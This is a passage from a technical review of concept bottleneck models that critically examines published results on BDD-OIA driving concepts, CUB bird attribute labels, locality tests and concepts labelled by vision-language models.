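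Adding concept labels raised concept F1 by 21 points and lowered action F1 by 3. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable where the annotations contradict the rules. The rules allow a left turn only if there is a reason for it (a left lane, a green light for left turns or traffic to follow) and nothing prevents it. In many frames labelled as allowing a left turn, the annotators marked none of these reasons. An extractor can get the action right in those frames only by predicting a reason that the annotators left out. Every version of DeepProbLog predicted that these reasons were absent, so concept labels did not prevent concept collapse for left turns.

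The paper's table of concept counts also suggests a problem with left turns. It lists 1,404 positive annotations for the three reasons to turn left and 12,264 for the corresponding reasons to turn right. However, it also lists 5,255 riders and only 233 cars as obstacles, so some rows may be in the wrong order.

The annotations were hard to learn, since an extractor trained only on them reached a concept F1 of just 60.3%. CBM-AUC, an older bottleneck model, scored 70.8% for actions and 62.1% for concepts, both higher than DeepProbLog with concept labels. It has a learned linear head and additional unnamed concepts, which may supply information that the annotations lack, so its predicted actions need not follow from the 21 named concepts.

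None of the DeepProbLog models processed the concepts separately, so these results do not show whether disentangling them would have helped. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that models with prototypes also reduce shortcuts on BDD-OIA, as measured by concept F1 and collapse.

*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reduces BDD-OIA to six traffic concepts and a single stop-or-go label, and adds an expert's prior knowledge about traffic. Before training, the researchers checked the stop rule against the released labels, and the two agreed in 97.1% of cases. Contradictions therefore seem much rarer for stopping than for left turns. But a single yes-or-no label gives little information about which of 64 concept combinations is present. Accordingly, the researchers found that choosing the most probable concepts for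 the predicted label hardly changes concept F1.

### Two sets of labels for the same birds

The bird photographs have two sets of concept labels. In the original data, one crowd worker per photograph recorded its attributes. Koh and colleagues replaced these labels with a majority vote for each species, so all photographs of a species share the same 112 values. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues found that the two sets agree on only about 82% of the image–attribute pairs, and on only 84% of the pairs where the workers were fully certain.

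A worker's label can differ from the species-level label because the bird's legs are out of view, because males and females have different plumage, or because the worker made a mistake. In about 64% of the disagreements, the worker marked an attribute as present that the species-level label marks as absent, so hidden body parts can't be the main cause.

A model can score 100% on the species-level labels without detecting any attributes, by recognising the species and looking up its list of attributes. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. This doesn't follow if the workers' mistakes cause some of the disagreement between the two sets of labels. The table shows how a perfectly faithful extractor would score if those mistakes were random, with the two sets agreeing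 on 82% of the pairs in every row.

| Extractor | Accuracy on species-level labels | Accuracy on photo-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, workers never wrong | 82% | 100% |
| Faithful, workers wrong 10% of the time | 90% | 90% |
| Faithful, workers wrong 18% of the time | 100% | 82% |
| Species lookup | 100% | 82% |

In the audit, a CBM trained on species-level labels scored 94.6% on those labels and 81.1% on the photo-level ones. These figures are close to those of the lookup, but a fairly faithful extractor could score similarly if the annotations were noisy. If the workers were wrong 18% of the time, we could not tell a faithful extractor from a lookup using these two accuracies.

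### How much the scores reveal about the species

The audit also measures how well classifiers can predict the species from the concepts. Given the photo-level annotations, the best of three classifiers correctly identified 37.5% of the test birds. Zabounidis and colleagues' bottleneck reached 37% when given such annotations. Many concept-based models identify more than 70% of the birds, so the annotated concepts alone can't explain their accuracy.

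However, a model can legitimately score above 37.5%. Suppose two equally common sparrow species differ only in whether the chest is striped, and workers record this correctly 80% of the time. A classifier given the annotations can identify about 80% of the sparrows correctly, while a model that detects the stripes perfectly is always right. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the centre of a reference band, but don't say how wide it is.

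To find out what trained models encode, they fitted linear probes to predict species from the concept scores. The table gives species accuracy in per cent.

| Labels | Model | Model's own head | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species-level | CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Species-level | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Photo-level | CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Photo-level | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

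The concept embedding model (CEM) was 7 to 15 points more accurate than a probe on its scores, but a probe on its concept vectors recovered nearly all of that difference. Someone who reads only the scores therefore misses part of what determines the label.

The ordinary CBM had a gap of 1 to 4 points. The paper suggests that the cause may be a difference in training between the head and the probe, or that this model may also partly bypass its concepts. The first explanation is more likely because the head of an ordinary CBM receives only concept scores.

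When the models had learned from species-level labels, rounding their scores to yes or no removed little information about the species. This is unsurprising because the correct yes-or-no values identify nearly every species. With photo-level labels, the CBM's rounded scores predicted the species with 52% accuracy, compared with 37.5% for the annotations it had learned from. The CBM may have averaged out the workers' mistakes, or recognised the species and predicted its usual attributes.

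### Four routes from the species to the scores

Information about the species can enter the scores through the part of the image that the extractor uses, through features that concepts share, through the length of the feature vectors and through training on species labels. To study these routes, Saralajew and colleagues built several versions of one model. Each version compares a learned vector $p_i$ for concept $i$ with the features $z_i(u,v)$ at every position in the image, and uses the best match as the score:

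$$s_i(x) = \max_{u,v}\, \cos\big(z_i(u,v),\, p_i\big)$$

All the versions in the next table learned from species-level labels. A "separate" projection computes different features for each concept, while a "shared" projection computes the same features for all concepts. Accuracies are percentages.

| Area behind each feature | Projection | Trained to predict | Concept accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
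| Large part of the image | Shared | Concepts | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Large part of the image | Separate | Concepts | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts | 77.2 | 20.6 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts and species | 70.6 | 55.0 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Separate | Concepts | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Separate | Concepts | 76.2 | 15.9 |

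Restricting each feature to a small patch had the largest effect. A patch of 33 × 33 pixels covers about 2% of the image, so a score for wing colour can't combine evidence from the wings, beak and background. With separate projections, this restriction lowered probe accuracy from 72% to 43%. Part of the drop reflects less accurate concepts, since accurate species-level attributes identify the species. But the version with a large field and a shared projection had twice the probe accuracy of the version with 17-pixel patches, at about the same concept accuracy. Visual context therefore seems to add information about the species that concept accuracy doesn't measure, although these two versions also differ in their projections.

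With 33-pixel patches, separating the projections raised concept accuracy from 77% to 90% and probe accuracy from 21% to 43%. The concept scores therefore became more informative about the species, whereas we might expect disentanglement to make them less so. According to the paper, a shared feature vector can't match two very different concept vectors at once, so the colour and pattern of a wing compete when they appear in the same patch.

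The length of a feature vector matters in an ordinary CBM because its score is a dot product:

$$s_i(x) = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert\cos\theta_i$$

Here $g(x)$ is the feature vector, $w_i$ is the weight vector of concept $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. A longer feature vector makes all the scores more extreme. Fixing the length of both vectors lowered species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy fell by only about one point. The paper concludes that vector length carries information about the species. But every version in the table uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, and one of them still reached a probe accuracy of 72%. Removing length therefore doesn't remove most of the information about the species, and species accuracy may have fallen to 3.4% partly because it is hard to train a head on scores with such a narrow range.

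Training on bird species labels as well as concepts caused the clearest divergence. The accuracy of a probe predicting species from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. This happened even though each concept had its own projection and each feature came from a small image patch.

Koh and colleagues found no such loss when they trained bird models jointly. Their extractor could use the whole photograph, and recognising the species helps to predict both the label and the species-level attributes. With small patches, predicting the label and predicting the attributes may conflict more. The weight of the concept loss could also explain the difference, because a small weight lets the label loss dominate.

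With all four routes restricted, probe accuracy was 43% for species-level labels and 25% for photo-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues consider both figures close to the 37.5% reference, which is generous given that they are 18 points apart. Changing the image network may also have changed more than patch size.

### Why exchanged heads still work

In the exchange test of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, connecting bird extractors to heads from other runs lowered accuracy by only half a point. This is compatible with the audit, because all the runs learned from the same species-level labels. An extractor that identifies a cardinal and outputs the cardinal's list of labels will work with any head that has learned these lists.

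The audit offers some direct evidence that a CEM outputs such lists. Saralajew and colleagues rounded its concept scores for each bird and found the species with the most similar list. The rounded scores differed from that list on only 3.9 of the 112 attributes on average, and the species was correct for 70.5% of the birds. Good attribute detectors would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from this test how the model arrived at the list. Swapping extractors trained on photo-level labels would be more informative, because those labels can differ between birds of the same species.

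### Which part of the image a score depends on

With 33-pixel patches, researchers can trace each score to the patch that produced it. In an image 224 pixels wide, the audit counts a location as correct if it is within about 34 pixels of the relevant body part. The audit includes only attributes that are present, that the model detects, and whose body part is visible.

| Body part | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on photo-level labels |
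|---|---|---|
| Bird's head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A randomly chosen location would be correct about 7% of the time. With species-level labels, the model often predicted wing and body attributes from the bird's head, the part that is particularly useful for telling species apart. It did this less with photo-level labels, but its locations for tails and legs were still about as inaccurate as random ones. Separate projections and small patches limit how much of the image can influence a score, but they don't ensure that the score depends on the right part.

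Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part that each attribute describes. In the model with small patches, this lowered the concept score by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.08 for blurring a random part of the image. In a CEM, the score fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The CEM's score may understate its response, because probabilities near 1 change little even when the raw score changes a lot. For example, when the raw score falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982.

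*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* made a similar comparison by blacking out either the concept's own region or an unrelated concept's region. It used the bird photographs and COCO, a set of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. The table shows the average change in the concept's predicted probability.

| Data and model | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
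|---|---|---|
| Birds, CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds, ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO, CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the bird images, hiding the tail changed the CBM's tail prediction hardly more than hiding another region did. The CBM distinguished regions better on COCO, perhaps because a bowl predicts a spoon less reliably than a bird's wings predict its tail. The paper suggests that CEMs and ProbCBMs may respect locality better, but on the bird images their predictions barely changed whichever region was hidden. This doesn't make their concept scores easier to trust than scores that respond to every region, because they barely respond even to the concept's own region.

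The paper also gives a formula for how accurately a model can infer one concept from others. Suppose $s$ known concept values each predict the missing concept with an error of at most $\alpha$, and each occurs with probability at least $\beta$. The formula then bounds the total error by

$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

With ten such clues, an $\alpha$ of 5% and a $\beta$ of 30%, the bound is about 8%. This requires the clues to be independent enough, since ten copies of the same clue are no better than one. Correlated attributes could still let an extractor predict a tail quite accurately without using any of the tail's pixels.

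Correlation isn't the only cause. The researchers also trained models on drawings in which the shape at each position was independent of the others. These models had perfect concept accuracy, but deliberately chosen changes outside a concept's region could shift the concept's predicted probability by at least 0.4 on average. Such changes can produce images unlike any in the data, so this is a much harsher test than hiding a tail.

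Training on more combinations of concepts made predictions more consistent between images with the same value of a concept, in the drawings and in both sets of photographs. But the researchers reduced the number of combinations by removing images, so the models trained on fewer combinations were also trained on fewer images.

### Concepts labelled by other models

Because human annotations are expensive, some newer bottleneck models learn from vision-language models, which relate images to text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares four of these bottleneck models with a CBM trained on human annotations. LaBo and the label-free CBM use similarity scores from CLIP, VLG-CBM uses the object detector Grounding DINO, and a simple baseline uses answers from LLaVA, a chatbot-like model. The data sets are Shapes3D, whose rendered scenes have 42 concepts;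 CelebA, with 39 facial attributes as concepts and gender as the label; and the bird photographs.

The study measures concept accuracy as an AUC, leakage with LEAK, disentanglement with DCI and impurity with OIS. The table shows three of the five models.

| Data set | Model | Label F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK | DCI | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
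| Shapes3D | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Shapes3D | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| CelebA | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| CelebA | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Birds | CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
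| Birds | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

On all three data sets, the label-free CBM predicted labels about as well as the ordinary CBM, although its concepts were much less accurate. The exact AUC values are puzzling, because random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5. They would make more sense as areas under a precision–recall curve, where random scores would give an area roughly equal to the concept's frequency, which averages about 0.12 for Shapes3D.

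The abstract states that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated, but the results section reports strong correlations for two of the three quality measures. Across 75 trained models, concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity. Only leakage was not strongly correlated with concept accuracy. The results do support the paper's other claim, that good label predictions don't guarantee good concepts.

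The low leakage scores on the birds may reflect the choice of concept labels. The label-free CBM's concept scores contain information about the species, since its linear head uses them to reach a label F1 of 0.68. LEAK counts this information only where the predicted concepts identify the species better than the true ones do. If the study used the standard species-level labels as the true concepts, a positive score was almost impossible, because those labels identify nearly every species. Photo-level labels would identify species much less well, so the same model could get a high LEAK score.

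Grounding DINO's annotations of the birds had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%, compared with 56% and 54% on CelebA. LLaVA also did much better on the birds than on the other data sets, but its prompt included the name of the image's class, so its answers could have been based on general information about the species instead of the photograph. These annotation tools date from 2021 to 2024. Newer ones may be more accurate, but they could still describe a typical bird of the species instead of the one in the photograph.

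### When the body part is out of view

Suppose a photograph shows a grey-winged bird whose tail is hidden behind a branch, and the model reports a grey tail. This may be correct according to the species-level label but wrong according to the photo-level label. The appropriate label depends on whether the concept is meant to describe the bird or the photograph. A birdwatcher might be happy with an inferred tail colour, but a radiologist who reads "bone spur" will want to know whether the x-ray shows one.

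Photographs of birds that differ from the rest of their species would be more useful for finding out how the model predicts the tail, since more photographs of typical birds won't reveal this. If the male and female have different plumage, for example, photographs of the less common one could show whether the model describes the individual bird or repeats the list for its species. Several people would need to annotate each photograph, because with only one annotator, an unusual bird looks the same in the data as an annotation mistake.
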